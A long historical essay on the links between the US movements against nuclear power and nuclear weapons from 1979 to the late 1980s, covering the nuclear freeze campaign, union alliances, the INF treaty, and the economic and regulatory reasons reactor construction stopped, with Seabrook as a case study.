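On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania came close to a meltdown. The accident drew most of the roughly 65,000 people who demonstrated in Washington on May 6. The White House Historical Association's *Nuclear Disarmament* calls the demonstration the largest rally against nuclear energy ever held in the capital. A coalition of more than 200 groups had organized it in three weeks. *The May 6 demonstration* (Marcy, 1979), a friendly account in a communist newspaper, reports that most of the organizers had expected about 35,000 people.

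The demonstrators demanded that the government stop the commercial use of nuclear power, The Press (1979) of New Zealand reported. Researchers surveyed 420 of them for a study of the movement by Ladd (1981). *Ideological Themes in the Antinuclear Movement*, which used a survey of the same size, found that demonstrators opposed nuclear power for varied reasons but agreed on shutting the plants. Such agreement is roughly what one would expect at a rally against reactors. The finding suggests that demonstrators could work together without agreeing on their reasons, but it doesn't show how many also wanted nuclear disarmament.

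Det danske Fredsakademi's *Kronologi over fredssagen og international politik 26. April 1980*, a Danish peace chronology that draws on the War Resisters League, reports that 50,000 people rallied on April 26, 1980, for an end to both nuclear power and nuclear weapons. Two days later, 1,500 people marched from the Department of Energy to the Pentagon, and police arrested about 600, including Benjamin Spock, the pediatrician from SANE's advertisement about fallout.

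The organizers of the rally issued five demands. They added the last one, "honor Native American treaties", quite late and apparently after considerable debate, Shapiro (1980) reports in *Prospects and Problems*, an essay in the radical magazine *Science for the People*. Shapiro taught physics at Fordham University and belonged to the SHAD Alliance, a New York group that opposed nuclear power. He took the episode as evidence of strong resistance to broadening the movement's issues.

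The resistance is a little surprising, because Native Americans had one of the best claims to a place in both causes. Navajo miners dug uranium for bombs in the 1940s and later for reactors. A health official told the newspaper of California's Abalone Alliance (1980) that some early mines had a hundred times the radioactivity the law allowed by 1980. In April 1979, according to LaDuke's *Uranium Mines on Native Land*, thousands of Navajo and Pueblo people protested at a uranium mine on Mount Taylor, a New Mexico mountain they consider sacred. So they opposed the mining itself, which a treaty protecting their land would have limited. A few months later, more than 10,000 people, including farmers, Native Americans and antinuclear activists, attended a ten-day gathering in the Black Hills of South Dakota, according to Science for the People.

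The 1980 rally drew about 15,000 fewer marchers than the 1979 rally, but the evidence can't show that the longer list of demands was the reason. The first rally came five weeks after a frightening accident and the second more than a year after it. Shapiro also blamed the recession, the revival of Cold War feeling and a new campaign against the draft, which competed for the same activists. The 1980 rally got little press coverage because it fell on the same weekend as the failed attempt to rescue the American hostages in Iran.

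### Coal miners and construction workers

The antinuclear movement wanted unions as partners more than any other group, and had the most trouble getting them. The AFL-CIO and the construction unions supported nuclear power. The Abalone Alliance counted more than 90,000 people building the country's 90 unfinished reactors. Construction workers demonstrated in Phoenix for one plant and resisted protests against another, at Diablo Canyon in California. A worker at Consolidated Edison, the New York utility, lost his post as a union representative for working with the SHAD Alliance, which wanted the company's reactors shut. A federal court ordered him reinstated until his lawsuit came to trial.

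There were still substantial exceptions. William Winpisinger, president of the Machinists, opposed both nuclear power and militarism, and drew criticism from members who worked in weapons plants. Several unions endorsed the April 1980 rally, including the Machinists, the main union of state and local government employees, and a district of the United Mine Workers. In their statement, they condemned a world "armed to the teeth with nuclear weapons" and called for closing nuclear power plants. They also said that many nuclear plants made material for bombs, which was true of some processing plants but not of commercial reactors.

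The unions wanted coal in place of reactors. Their statement described it as cheap, almost inexhaustible and safe to mine and burn with existing technology, and left solar and wind power as a longer-term goal. A well-organized group of coal miners and steelworkers marched at the rally chanting "No Nukes, Use Coal". Others at the rally wanted solar panels and windmills, and many of them believed that small-scale energy would make society less centralized and more equal. Shapiro thought that belief naive, since large companies could mass-produce solar collectors too, but he noted that the miners' chant "does not sit well" with those who held it.

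The miners resembled the bootleggers in Bruce Yandle's account of regulation, since every canceled reactor could mean more demand for coal, but they marched openly and said what they wanted. Miners and antinuclear activists could agree on closing reactors, but they would disagree over what to build instead. Some opponents of nuclear power were already willing to compromise. A member of the Abalone Alliance's labor task force proposed converting Diablo Canyon to run on gas, coal, oil or fuel made from plants, partly because this would create at least 1,000 construction jobs, and described fossil fuels as a bridge to renewable energy.

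Narrower agreements with workers went more smoothly. In January 1980, activists learned that temporary workers at the Pilgrim reactor in Massachusetts were unhappy with their employer. They wrote a leaflet about the workers' complaints and the plant's safety record, then four of them picketed the entrance. About 220 workers refused to cross the line. The company fired them but rehired them all after their union filed charges. The workers objected to long shifts, unsafe conditions and the hiring of outside contractors, and nobody had asked them to oppose nuclear power.

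### What each side gained and gave up

The movement against nuclear power gave opponents of nuclear weapons a great deal of energy. Their own cause had seemed less immediate since testing moved underground, whereas a reactor was visible and had a fence that people could climb. The protest methods used at Seabrook soon spread to weapons sites. About 10,000 people demonstrated at Rocky Flats in April 1980. Epstein's *Political Protest and Cultural Revolution* traces the Livermore Action Group, which protested against a weapons laboratory in California, back to the Clamshell and Abalone alliances. Epstein joined the group and went to jail with about a thousand others for blocking the laboratory's road. If Boyer is right that enthusiasm for peaceful uses of atomic energy had muted fear of the bomb, distrust of reactors may also have helped to revive that fear, though this is harder to show.

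The reactor campaign, in turn, gained the peace movement's organizers and institutions. The Abalone Alliance published its newspaper as a project of the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organization that also housed Mobilization for Survival's local offices. A 1978 directory of groups opposed to nuclear power included dozens of local branches of the Friends, the War Resisters League and Clergy and Laity Concerned, which had opposed the Vietnam War. Few local committees formed to stop a single plant could have built such a network themselves.

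Some of the problems came from the tactics that the two sides now shared. Shapiro observed that civil disobedience creates strong ties among people who go to jail together, and that in SHAD these small groups had drawn members away from the neighborhood chapters, most of which collapsed. Much of the work of persuading strangers ended when the chapters did. Civil disobedience also excluded people on parole, undocumented workers and anyone who would lose a job over an arrest. Shapiro thought this partly explained why the movement remained almost entirely white, but he also blamed a lack of effort to understand minorities' concerns.

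The movement also lost credibility, though this is harder to measure. A reader wrote to the Abalone Alliance's newspaper that moderate friends dismissed it as "radical garbage", despite its valuable information. The editors replied that opposing nuclear power and weapons was "not politically neutral", because it raised the question of who controls technology. That was a reasonable position for people who wanted to change society, but it didn't much help someone trying to convince a Republican town council that the local evacuation plan wouldn't work. Shapiro valued the movement mainly as a way to turn its members against capitalism, and thought that nuclear power could be beaten without doing so. If people with his priorities had taken over, it would have been a fairly clear case of capture, but they didn't, partly because the other members kept resisting.

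The peace movement gave up some potential allies by opposing reactors. Hans Bethe, a physicist who had worked for the test ban, was among the best-known defenders of nuclear power in the 1970s. A disarmament group that accepted all four goals of Mobilization for Survival was asking scientists like Bethe, who already wanted to limit nuclear weapons, to also reject a technology they considered safe and necessary. The AFL-CIO was a smaller loss, because it probably would not have joined a disarmament campaign anyway.

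Several groups declined to combine the two causes. Most unions continued to support nuclear power, most local opponents of reactors kept their separate organizations, and the large rally of 1979 was about power plants. The most consequential refusal came from arms control advocates, who left reactors out of the nuclear freeze campaign they began in 1980. The campaign asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons.

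## The nuclear freeze campaign and its effect on weapons policy

In 1979 Randall Forsberg was trying to persuade American peace groups to agree on one achievable goal. Forsberg, a defense researcher, had worked at a peace research institute in Stockholm and was studying for a doctorate at MIT. According to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, she first suggested two goals, a halt to the nuclear arms race and a policy of nonintervention abroad. In a December speech to the annual meeting of Mobilization for Survival, she dropped nonintervention.

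Several groups behind Mobilization for Survival already wanted the United States to unilaterally stop making and deploying nuclear weapons. Forsberg told them that if they asked the Soviet Union to stop too, "the great majority of the American people would completely agree with you".

### One halt on both sides

Forsberg's institute and three religious peace groups published her "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" in April 1980. In it she proposed that both superpowers stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons, along with the missiles and new planes meant mainly to deliver them. She described this as a verifiable first step, with reductions to follow.

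The two governments had signed an arms control treaty, SALT II, in 1979, but the Soviet Union then invaded Afghanistan and the Senate never voted on the treaty. Forsberg had thought it weak. Kemper, in *More Than a Freeze*, quotes her complaint that it "essentially codified the next generation of nuclear weapons on both sides". A freeze would have stopped that generation before either side built it. The freeze was still a moderate proposal by the standards of the European peace movements, most of which wanted disarmament.

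Critics doubted that the American and Soviet arsenals were equal enough to freeze. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* (1982) counted at least 19 new or improved Soviet strategic missiles since 1971 and only three American ones. On this view, a freeze would preserve a Soviet lead and leave the Soviets little reason to negotiate it away. The paper also called a freeze very hard or even impossible to verify.

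### Why reactors stayed out

Forsberg's demand did not mention nuclear power. According to Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With*, Mobilization for Survival had proposed a three-year moratorium on both nuclear weapons and nuclear power, so her audience already had a joint demand available when she offered a narrower one. Neither Wittner nor Kemper reports her giving a reason specific to reactors, but in Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable* she said of her general approach that the goal "had to be simple, effective and bilateral in order to involve people". A ban on American power plants would not have been bilateral, and it would have lost her the support of the many Americans who wanted more plants.

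The three groups that published the Call with her, including the American Friends Service Committee, had also backed Mobilization for Survival. They presumably had not changed their minds about reactors, but they left the subject out of this one campaign, as partners in a limited coalition can.

European activists linked nuclear power to nuclear weapons more openly. In the same month, British and other campaigners issued an appeal for European Nuclear Disarmament, which appears in the Wilson Center's *The Euromissiles Crisis and the End of the Cold War, 1977-1987* (2009). They said the spread of reactors made the spread of nuclear weapons more likely, but they asked governments only to remove weapons, bases and weapons research from Europe, not to close power stations.

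The freeze proposal involved the nuclear industry in one respect, because a halt to weapons production would have to cover the material in the bombs. In a discussion published by the Federation of American Scientists, one specialist thought that existing inspection techniques could verify such a halt, with visits to certain nuclear facilities. This would not have required closing the plants. The specialist also pointed out that each side could keep adding to its weapons despite the halt if it had many tens of tons of material in storage.

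Leaving reactors out of the freeze campaign brought in partners whom the joint program had excluded. Hans Bethe, the physicist who had defended nuclear power throughout the 1970s, supported the freeze. So did the Union of Concerned Scientists, which had fought reactor permits in the same years and, according to Maar, now considered its other concerns "too small compared with nuclear war". The AFL-CIO declined to endorse California's freeze measure in 1982 because it wanted the Senate to ratify SALT II first, but Wittner reports that it and 25 national unions backed the freeze by October 1983. The federation supported nuclear power and had seemed an unlikely ally for the peace movement of the late 1970s. It seems to have been open to a disarmament campaign as long as the campaign did not threaten its members' jobs.

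### How far the freeze spread

The campaign faced its first electoral test in November 1980. Randy Kehler, who had spent 22 months in prison for refusing to cooperate with the draft, and other activists in western Massachusetts had collected more than 12,000 signatures to put a freeze on the ballot. Ronald Reagan, who won the presidency in the same election, carried 33 of the communities that voted on the freeze, and the freeze passed in 30 of them.

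After that, the organizers took care to look respectable. They turned down offers of office space from East Coast peace groups and put their headquarters in St. Louis. The counts below come from Wittner.

| Date | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|
| November 1980 | Towns in western Massachusetts | 59 of 62 in favor |
| March 1982 | Vermont town meetings | 159 of 180 in favor |
| Fall 1982 | State referenda | 9 of 10 in favor |
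| Fall 1982 | City and county referenda | All but 3 of 37 in favor |
| By November 1983 | City councils | More than 370 endorsements |
| By November 1983 | County councils | 71 endorsements |
| By November 1983 | State legislatures | One or both houses in 23 states |

Almost a million people attended the campaign's rally in New York on June 12, 1982, the largest political demonstration the country had seen. The slogan, "Freeze the Arms Race—Fund Human Needs", combined Forsberg's demand with one of the four goals of Mobilization for Survival, but left out another, a ban on nuclear power. About a third of the American electorate could vote on freeze referenda that fall, though these had no legal force over weapons. California's only required the governor to write to the president.

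Polls in 1983 found that, on average, 72% of people favored a freeze and 20% opposed it. Kemper cites an analysis by J. Michael Hogan and Ted Smith, who found that people wanted a freeze only if it bound both sides, the government could verify it, and the two arsenals were about equal. In 1984, 82% opposed disarming unilaterally. Forsberg's decision to make the moratorium bilateral was therefore probably essential. Hogan and Smith also found that opinions about nuclear weapons had barely changed since the Second World War, so the campaign seems to have gathered existing opinion behind one demand more than it changed people's minds.

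The single demand also let people who disagreed about much else work together. In California, feminists and Roman Catholic bishops supported the same measure. The bishops' national conference backed a halt to the arms race in a pastoral letter that also condemned abortion and urged peace activists who disagreed to reconsider. Opponents saw this division as a weakness, and an anonymous memo that circulated in the Reagan administration in December 1982 recommended pushing "THE ABORTION ISSUE" to draw Catholics away from the freeze. But the campaign had no position on abortion, whereas an organization with a full program would have had to choose one and lose either the bishops or the feminists.

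### From "immediately" to "when and how"

In March 1982, Senators Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, and Mark Hatfield, a Republican, introduced a resolution calling on the two governments to "decide when and how to achieve" a freeze. Forsberg had asked for an immediate freeze, and she and other leaders were disappointed. A president could have signed the resolution and kept building missiles for years while deciding. That April, the Federation of American Scientists was more hopeful. It predicted in *Reagan Administration Confronts the Freeze and a Rising Popular Consciousness* (1982) that voters might come to punish legislators who obstructed the freeze, much as the anti-abortion movement did.

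The House sponsors tied their version of the freeze resolution to the ratification of SALT II and to the talks on long-range weapons that Reagan had proposed. It lost 204 to 202 in August 1982, when members adopted a substitute that the administration preferred. The sponsors tried again after the midterm elections. Members debated for more than 40 hours and added amendments that made the text advisory. The House passed it in early May 1983 with 278 votes in favor. Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defense, assured NATO allies that it did not matter.

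Later that month, the House voted to release $625 million for testing and deploying 100 MX missiles, each of which could carry ten warheads. (Kemper says two months later, apparently counting from the start of the debate in March.) The MX was one of the most obvious weapons the freeze would have stopped. In November the Republican-controlled Senate rejected the freeze resolution.

The two House votes are strong evidence that the resolution had become so weak that members could support it without giving anything up. A representative could satisfy voters with one vote and the Pentagon with the other. But the campaign may still have had some effect on weapons production. Meyer points out that the government built fewer MX missiles and B-1 bombers than planners had proposed, and built them more slowly, and he partly credits campaigns against those weapons. These were cuts to particular weapons,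 though, and production was never frozen.

### Willens, the Democrats and Reagan

The California measure, Proposition 12, began with two Unitarian activists, Jo and Nick Seidita, who had the support of 84 groups by August 1981. Then Harold Willens, a millionaire long active in the Democratic Party, joined and largely took over. He brought money, press coverage and the approval of moderates. He made decisions in Los Angeles and expected everyone else to follow them, because he feared that a "stupid, silly fringe group" would capture the campaign. The campaign spent about $2 million on advertising. One activist complained to the journalist Paul Loeb that it had not built networks that could produce 100 letters to a representative at short notice. The freeze campaign lacked roughly that kind of network when Congress voted on the MX missile.

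Willens cut the measure's links to other issues, and Kemper writes that it ended up as a tame appeal. On weapons this seems too harsh, since the ballot text, which the Heritage Foundation reprinted, still called on both governments to "immediately halt" testing, production and deployment. It was stronger than Kennedy's resolution, but it did not call for moving money from weapons to civilian needs, one of Forsberg's long-term goals. Proposition 12 passed by 52% to 48%. Voters in Michigan and New Jersey also approved freezes, with versions that included spending clauses. New Jersey's promised the savings to "human needs and tax reduction". A narrower text was therefore not necessary for winning, although California was a harder test because Reagan had campaigned against the freeze in his home state.

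The Democrats, who mainly wanted to defeat Reagan, narrowed the campaign in a different way. The organizers wanted a freeze whoever was president. The two aims were easy to confuse because Reagan's officials talked openly about fighting and winning a limited nuclear war while his administration ordered new missiles, bombers and warheads. Kemper concludes that many people backed the freeze more to protest against Reagan's policies than to endorse Forsberg's idea. In speeches, the freeze became a complaint about generals and politicians who ignored the people.

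The Democrats put the freeze in their 1984 platform, and the campaign's political arm, Freeze Voter '84, worked to defeat Reagan. But the party also supported new land-based and submarine missiles and the deployment of American missiles in Europe. In 1980 the freeze had won in towns that voted for Reagan. By 1984 its success depended on defeating him, and he easily beat Walter Mondale, the Democratic nominee. The Democrats had at least partly captured the campaign by adopting its slogan and replacing its aim with their own.

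### Why the campaign faded

Press coverage of the freeze campaign fell sharply after 1983, and the 1984 election used up most of the campaign's money and volunteers. The campaign merged with SANE in 1987. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty that year, but by then the movement had been shrinking for about three years.

Meyer thinks disarmament movements grow when experts take their argument to the public because they have lost faith that officials will listen. These movements decline when institutions appear able to manage the problem again, even if they have not solved it. In his words, responding to activists "makes it harder to continue to mobilize". Protest seems less urgent, and a simple demand no longer holds together people who wanted different things. Reagan softened his language and resumed talks, and the freeze movement declined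 while military spending kept rising.

White House records show that some officials wanted this outcome. In April 1982 Red Cavaney, a presidential aide, advised against confronting the movement directly and suggested working through the press and friendly think tanks to "counter the public momentum". Another aide argued that the administration could not win over much of the movement without adopting its language. In March 1983, during the House debate, Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned missile shield that critics called Star Wars. The physicist Edward Teller had recommended the technology to Reagan the previous summer as a good reply to freeze advocates. The shield offered frightened people protection without requiring an agreement with Moscow, and Forsberg's demand did not cover it.

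Maar thinks the missile shield and the politicians' compromises hurt the campaign most. Soviet forces also shot down a Korean airliner that September, which made a bargain with Moscow harder to defend. These explanations are mostly compatible with Meyer's. *Coalitions and Political Movements* (Rochon and Meyer 1997) uses the freeze to develop a theory of movements as coalitions. On that view, the campaign declined partly because its partners left once they had what they needed, and the politicians needed the least.

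The campaign's breadth did not protect it, and a longer list of goals might not have either. About 500 sizable peace organizations were still active in 1986, working on issues that included American policy in Central America. Together they had more goals than the freeze campaign but, as Kemper notes, no shared slogan.

### Credit for the 1987 treaty

In December 1987, Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty, which eliminated both countries' land-based missiles with ranges of roughly 300 to 3,400 miles. Wittner gives the peace movement most of the credit for the breakthrough. Reagan had opposed every nuclear arms control agreement that earlier presidents negotiated, but in April 1982, a month after Kennedy and Hatfield introduced their resolution, he began saying that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". In the fall of 1983, with protests spreading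 in the United States and Europe, he told his secretary of state, George Shultz, that he might propose eliminating all nuclear weapons to the Soviet leader at the time. David Gergen, the White House communications director, recalled that many officials saw the freeze as a "dagger pointed at the heart" of the defense program. Gorbachev met with Western activists and said his thinking had absorbed the demands of antiwar organizations.

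The freeze campaign is a less likely cause of the return to arms talks. According to the History News Network, Reagan's first secretary of state wanted negotiations partly because support for disarmament was growing in West Germany and other European countries. Reagan committed to talks in May 1981, after a visit from the West German chancellor, and that fall he proposed the "zero option", under which NATO would cancel its new missiles if the Soviets scrapped theirs. All of this happened before the freeze campaign had much national presence, and the West German protests against the missiles probably had more influence.

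The treaty also differed from what the American campaign had asked for. A freeze in 1982 would have left the Soviet medium-range missiles in place, and European activists complained that the Americans did not treat the new NATO missiles as a high priority. Supporters of Reagan's approach can argue that deploying those missiles gave the Soviets a reason to trade. This is what Reagan meant when he said a freeze would remove their incentive to negotiate. A former activist recalled for ZNetwork that George Bush went further, saying the Cold War would still be going on if the country had listened to "all those nuclear freezers".

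Other historians give the credit to Reagan, who they say sincerely hated nuclear weapons. Maar replies that this ignores both domestic politics and how much Reagan had done to speed up the arms race. But the White House memos that Maar relies on are ambiguous evidence. They show that the movement affected what the president said, but also suggest that aides chose some of his words to make the movement go away.

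The freeze campaign therefore probably made arms control politically safer and confrontation riskier. It's much less clear that the treaty depended on the campaign. Maar notes that most observers saw the zero option as a stalling tactic until Gorbachev was willing to accept something like it. Kemper concludes that opposition politics, diplomacy and protest together produced the treaty, which is vague but probably right. At a Wilson Center discussion of Wittner's work, a former government historian and a retired arms negotiator accepted the main argument but disputed important points.

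### A narrow demand or a wider movement

Some disarmament advocates want to repeat the freeze. A Common Dreams writer (2018) argued that peace groups lacked a strategy they could all support and offered the freeze as a model. An earlier Common Dreams article, *Framing Matters* (2012), attributed the campaign's power to an idea much simpler than most arms negotiations, that both sides should stop where they are and then reduce together.

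M.V. Ramana, who holds a chair in disarmament at the University of British Columbia, draws the opposite lesson. In *Time for a course correction?*, he observes that disarmament rallies now attract dozens of people, while huge crowds have marched for racial justice, for action on climate change and against Donald Trump. He concludes that the nuclear threat no longer mobilizes people by itself, and that disarmament groups should organize alongside movements on the environment, inequality and migrants' rights. He also warns that expanding nuclear energy would help more countries make weapons. His article appeared on the site of Beyond Nuclear International, which opposes both reactors and bombs.

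Ramana is right about the crowds, but people who march for the climate may not put much pressure on missile policy. When SANE joined the movement against the Vietnam War, disarmament soon became a minor item on its agenda. If Meyer is right that political conditions explain most of the rise and fall of these movements, the small rallies of the 2020s don't show that a narrow demand has stopped working, since peace groups were also struggling in the mid-1970s, before the freeze campaign. Meyer does see one new obstacle to a second freeze, which is that in a more polarized country, support from one party is likely to produce opposition from the other.

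We can't tell from the history of the freeze how combining the campaigns against nuclear weapons and nuclear power affected arms policy. The joint program of 1977 and the freeze of 1980 drew on many of the same groups, and only the freeze reached Congress. But the accident at Three Mile Island, the invasion of Afghanistan and Reagan's election all happened after the joint program began and before the freeze reached Congress, and any disarmament campaign would probably have grown after them. The accident also seems to have helped the freeze by making people more afraid of anything nuclear. The campaign against nuclear power may have contributed more to the freeze through that fear and the activists it trained than through a shared list of demands, though no one has measured either effect.

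Opponents of the joint approach can't show that it delayed an arms treaty, since SALT II failed for other reasons, and its supporters can't name an American weapon that the fight against reactors stopped. The clearest success came from a much narrower link between the two causes. In *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control* (2021), an interview, the physicist Frank von Hippel describes his work for a treaty to end the production of weapons material and an effort that stopped the American government from promoting plutonium as a reactor fuel. That effort addressed the one part of the power industry that produced material usable in a bomb, and it did not require anyone to oppose the rest.

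## Why reactor building stopped in the United States

American utilities seem to have stopped building reactors mainly because they needed less electricity than they had expected and could no longer afford the plants. Orders collapsed in 1975, two years before the mass arrests at Seabrook and four years before the accident at Three Mile Island. Utilities ordered no reactors from 1979 through 2003, and they canceled almost half of the 259 they had ordered before 1979. People who opposed nuclear power in the 1970s got most of what they asked for, and their protests probably had some part in what happened after 1975.

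### Orders, cancellations and completions

The counts below come from the *Annual Energy Review 2003*, published by the Energy Information Administration, the statistical agency of the U.S. Department of Energy. The agency counts reactors rather than plants because many plants have two or more reactors. The closest date in its records to a reactor's completion is the date it received a full-power license.

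| Period | Ordered | Canceled | Licensed for full power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1953–1965 | 29 | 0 | 14 |
| 1966–1971 | 109 | 0 | 14 |
| 1972–1974 | 108 | 16 | 36 |
| 1975–1978 | 13 | 37 | 17 |
| 1979–1982 | 0 | 48 | 10 |
| 1983–2003 | 0 | 23 | 41 |
| Total | 259 | 124 | 132 |

Utilities ordered 42 reactors in 1973, more than in any other year, then 28 in 1974 and four in 1975. The Arab oil embargo began in October 1973, and in the second half of 1974 utilities put off about half of all their nuclear projects, according to a government report quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*. The embargo raised the price of electricity and slowed the economy, so people used less power than utilities had planned for. This reduced the need for new reactors, even though they can replace plants that burn oil.

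Utilities canceled 124 reactors, 53 of them before the Three Mile Island accident. The later cancellations were more expensive. According to the Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983), construction had not started on any of the reactors canceled before 1980, but it had started on 18 of the 40 canceled from 1980 through 1982. Still, 51 reactors received full-power licenses after 1978, so the accident did not stop most of the plants that were well under way.

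### Less demand and more expensive money

For the 1983 study, researchers looked into the 100 reactors canceled by the end of 1982. They took the reasons from the written decisions of state regulators in the costliest cases, and otherwise asked the utilities. Many cancellations had more than one reason:

- lower forecasts of demand, for 52 reactors
- trouble raising money, for 44
- changing or uncertain regulation, for 38
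- a better price from another source of power, for 18
- a state's refusal to certify the plant, for 6

These answers call for some caution, because a utility would rather blame the economy or its regulators than its own managers. The researchers also didn't try to measure how much each reason mattered. But industry-wide figures support the two most common answers.

Until 1973, utilities expected summer peak demand to grow by about 7 percent a year or more, which doubles it in ten years. By 1982 they expected between 1.8 and 4.2 percent, depending on the region. At 3 percent, demand grows by about a third in a decade, and demand in 1972 would not double until around 1995. A utility that had planned a reactor in 1972 because it expected demand to double by 1982 might reasonably conclude that it didn't need the reactor.

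Borrowing became much more expensive too. The yield on new A-rated utility bonds rose from 4.7 percent in 1965 to 13.4 percent in 1980. The price of private utilities' shares fell from 2.3 times the value of the assets behind them to 0.7 times, so issuing new shares hurt the existing owners. Most state regulators did not let a company charge customers for a plant until it was running. A company halfway through building a reactor therefore had large debts and no income from the plant.

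These problems affected every kind of power plant, but reactors took longer to build than coal plants and cost 30 to 100 percent more. Between 1972 and 1982, utilities canceled almost 110,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity and only about 23,000 megawatts of fossil-fuel capacity. Antinuclear protesters had little to do with this, although angry customers did press regulators to hold down electricity rates.

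### How delay raises cost

A utility pays interest on what it has spent until the plant starts to earn money. Suppose it spends a total of C, spread evenly over T years, at an interest rate of r that compounds continuously. Each dollar spent at time t gathers interest for the remaining T − t years, so it costs e^(r(T − t)) dollars by the time the plant is complete. Adding up all the spending gives the total at completion:

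C(e^(rT) − 1)/(rT)

At 12 percent interest, a plant that takes six years to build costs 1.46 times C, and one that takes twelve years costs 2.24 times C. The second plant is about 53 percent more expensive, although it contains the same concrete and labor. At 3 percent, the extra six years would add only about 10 percent. Delay was therefore a much bigger threat to a project in 1981 than it would have been in 1965.

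The formula assumes that a slower project also spends its money more slowly. A delay after the plant is finished costs far more, because interest then accumulates on the whole sum. If the utility finished in six years and waited another six for permission to start the plant, the cost at 12 percent interest would be about 3 times C. Opponents can therefore do the owner much more financial harm by holding up a finished plant than by delaying groundbreaking.

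The 12 percent figure includes inflation, so in that respect it overstates the burden. Real interest rates on reactor loans, which subtract inflation, were negative in five of the years between 1971 and 1981, according to the Energy Information Administration's *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs*. Real rates rose sharply only after 1981.

### Design changes, management and safety rules

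The same study covered 75 reactors on which construction began between 1966 and 1977. In 1982 dollars, the earliest cost about $700 per kilowatt of capacity, including financing, and those begun in 1974 and 1975 cost about $3,100. Roughly three-quarters of the increase came from using more labor, materials and equipment. Financing and other costs that build up over time accounted for the rest.

Delay might still have mattered in other ways. A reactor that took 1 percent longer to build tended to need 1.2 percent more in labor and materials. The researchers thought the extra time was a proxy for problems they couldn't measure, such as redesigns, idle crews, low morale and redone work, rather than the cause itself. Some of these problems came from new safety rules and others from bad management. That distinction matters most for estimating how much opponents added to the cost, but the researchers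 could not separate the two.

There is fairly good evidence that management mattered. Under the same federal rules, utilities that managed their own construction built reactors for about 35 percent less than those that hired outside firms, though better-run utilities may have been more likely to run their own projects. Utilities had also switched to bigger reactors before anyone had much experience with them. By the early 1970s they were buying designs up to six times as large as any in operation, Bupp (1985) writes in *Seabrook*. A larger reactor would have been cheaper per kilowatt if it had taken no longer to build, but it usually took longer, and the extra time added more to the cost than the larger size saved.

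The cost overruns also began before there was much of an antinuclear movement. Utilities that started reactors in 1966 and 1967 expected them to take 52 months and cost $298 per kilowatt before financing. They took 91 months and cost $623. For reactors started in 1974 and 1975, utilities expected 68 months and $615, but construction took 132 months and cost $2,346.

Opponents influenced the safety rules. Outside critics pushed the Atomic Energy Commission to hold 125 days of hearings in 1972 and 1973 on whether emergency cooling systems would prevent a catastrophic accident, and the commission then tightened its rules. Bupp, an energy consultant, thinks the critics had the stronger case, and that the many redesigns that followed were the basic reason new plants cost more than old ones. Shapiro, writing from inside the movement, made the same claim more approvingly. Yet utilities ordered a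 record number of reactors during the hearings, so they either weren't worried or didn't foresee the cost. It also seems wrong to attribute the whole cost of fixing a real defect to protest.

The Three Mile Island accident led to a ten-month halt to operating licenses, more design changes, and a requirement that state and local governments have approved evacuation plans before a plant could open. The evacuation rule gave governors and counties a way to stop a finished reactor from opening.

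### Seabrook

Public Service Company of New Hampshire first tried to build a nuclear plant near Portsmouth in 1969. The Atomic Energy Commission refused because B-52 bombers carrying nuclear bombs flew from a nearby air base, and one might crash into the reactor. The company took two years to find another site. This was probably the most direct effect that nuclear weapons had on the project.

The company chose Seabrook in 1972 and ordered two reactors, which it planned to finish by 1979 and 1981. Bupp gives the estimates for the pair:

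| Date | Estimated cost of both reactors |
|---|---|
| 1972 | $0.9 billion |
| 1976 | $2 billion |
| March 1979 | $2.6 billion |
| March 1980 | $3.2 billion |
| End of 1981 | $3.6 billion |
| Late 1982 | $5.25 billion |
| March 1984 | $6.9 billion (owner) or $10.1 billion (builder) |

The most effective early opponent was a local group, the Seacoast Anti-Pollution League. It objected to two cooling tunnels that would take in more than a billion gallons of seawater a day and return it about forty degrees warmer, which the group said would harm shellfish. The regional head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) approved the tunnels in June 1975, then rejected them in November 1976. The EPA's national head approved them in 1977, a court overturned the approval on procedural grounds in February 1978, and the national head approved them again that August. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission,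 which had taken over the Atomic Energy Commission's work on safety, twice stopped construction during the dispute.

Bupp's claim that the dispute paralyzed Seabrook for three years is too strong if it means that nobody was building. The company didn't get a construction permit until July 1976, and the stoppages afterward lasted about half a year in 1977 and three weeks in 1978. A 1978 article in the magazine *Regulation* gives a similar figure for the first stoppage and quotes the regulators describing "a system strangling itself and the economy in red tape". The league started the dispute, and the agencies' reversals prolonged it.

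The Clamshell Alliance's occupations, by contrast, don't seem to have delayed the plant noticeably. Bupp's history of the project doesn't mention them.

Customers' opposition to higher rates hurt the company more. In May 1977, state regulators approved a 20 percent rate increase, half of it to pay for Seabrook. The legislature responded by passing a ban on charging customers for unfinished plants, but Governor Meldrim Thomson vetoed it. Hugh Gallen made the charges a main issue in the 1978 election, beat Thomson and signed a new ban. The company could no longer afford its half of the project. In 1980 it reported net income of $60 million, but this included $72 million in returns on its unfinished plants that it had not yet collected.

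Bupp blames regulators for Seabrook's problems in the 1970s and the company's managers for the later ones. By 1980 it was clear that Seabrook's electricity would be expensive for years, and the company could have written off the project without going bankrupt, but it borrowed more instead. It stopped work on the second reactor in September 1983, when that reactor was less than a quarter complete, and canceled it later in the decade. POWER (2018), a trade magazine, says the company had spent $800 million on the second reactor, and NIRS, an antinuclear group, says $900 million.

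State law gave the company another strong reason to finish the plant. *Seabrook financing OK'd; completion still in doubt* reports that the law barred the company from charging customers for a canceled plant, so regulators approved $525 million more in financing to avoid a bankruptcy.

Seabrook's first reactor was ready to run by the fall of 1986, Time reported, but political and public opposition kept it shut. Part of its emergency zone was in Massachusetts, whose governor refused to submit an evacuation plan. The company filed for bankruptcy in 1988, the first major private utility to do so since the Depression. The reactor started up in June 1990. By then, according to RE Magazine's *A Nightmare Named Seabrook*, the project had cost $6.6 billion and two smaller partners had also gone bankrupt.

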